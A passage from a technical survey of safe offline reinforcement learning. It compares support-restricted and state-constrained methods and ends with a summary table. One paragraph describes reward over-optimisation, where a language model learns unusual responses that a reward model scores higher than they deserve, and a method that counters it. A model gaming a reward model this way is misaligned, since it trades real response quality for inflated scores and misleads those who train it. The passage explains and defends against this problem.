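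None of these methods distinguishes safe actions from common ones. If half the recorded drivers speed, speeding is well supported by the data. This fits the comparison by Kushwaha and colleagues, in which policies that imitated only the safe records stayed within the cost limit far more often than policies that imitated all of them. If the data are perfectly safe, an exact support restriction gives the same protection that the support theorem establishes for the KL-weighted backup.

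State-constrained offline learning, proposed in 2025, restricts the states instead of the actions. The agent may take an unrecorded action if it leads to a recorded state. This could help the warehouse robot whose controller always took the longer route. If both ends of a shortcut appear in the records and a single action connects them, the robot can take the shortcut.

This idea is attractive for safety because the safe set is itself a set of states. If the environment is deterministic and every recorded state is safe, the agent stays safe as long as it moves only between recorded states. It can continue from any of them by repeating the recorded action, except from the last state of each recording. But the agent has to predict where an untried action leads, and a wrong prediction can cause an accident. If the dynamics are random, an action might usually lead to a recorded state but occasionally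 to a hole, so the agent would have to know every possible outcome.

Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization, also from 2025, applies a supported backup to language models. Developers often train these models to earn high scores from a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people prefer. The reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those in its training data, so a language model can learn to produce unusual responses that score higher than they should, a problem called reward over-optimisation. The method treats the reward model's training data as the behaviour policy and lowers the value of next tokens that the data doesn't support.

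The unreliable score plays the same role as the false value of U, but it risks a bad response rather than a physical accident. As with other fitted networks, every token has a nonzero probability, so someone has to choose the probability below which a token counts as outside the support.

### How the methods compare

The table assumes that each method has the information it was designed to use. "Zero weight" means that a forbidden or unsupported action has no effect on the target.

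| Method | What must be known | Unsafe experience needed? | Exactly zero weight? | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-weighted backup | A safe behaviour policy or safe records | No | Yes without smoothing, no with it | One solution; safety if π_b is perfectly safe and there is no smoothing |
| Guardian, Cai and colleagues | Which actions are safe in every state | No | Yes | Executed actions obey the rule; convergence only for the maximum |
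| RECREG, exact mode, Goodall and Belardinelli | The safety rule and all transition probabilities | No | No, the action's value becomes zero | A limit on total risk from the first episode |
| RECREG, learned modes | The safety rule | Yes | No, the action's value becomes zero | The same limit, but only after enough visits to every state and action |
| Joint value, Rao and colleagues | A safety margin for every state | Yes | No, its value is capped | Safety and best reward in a table, from a nearly safe start |
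| Constraints Penalized Q-learning, Xu and colleagues | Records with costs | Yes, in the records | Yes, if its estimated cost is over the limit | High estimated costs for rare actions |
| Safe Diffusion Q-learning, Kushwaha and colleagues | Records with costs | Yes, in the records | No | Expected cost near the limit if the cost estimates are accurate |
| BCQ | Records | No | Yes, below the cut-off in the discrete version | Safety only if the data are safe and the support estimate is exact |
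| BEAR | Records | No | No | No separate safety guarantee |
| Supported Value Regularization | Records | No | No, its value is lowered | Safety only if the data are safe and unsupported values stay low |
| State-constrained learning | Records and a way to predict next states | No | Yes, if it leads outside the recorded states | Safety only if the recorded states are safe and the predictions are right |
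| Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization | The reward model's training data | No | No, its value is lowered | Protection against unreliable scores, not physical danger |
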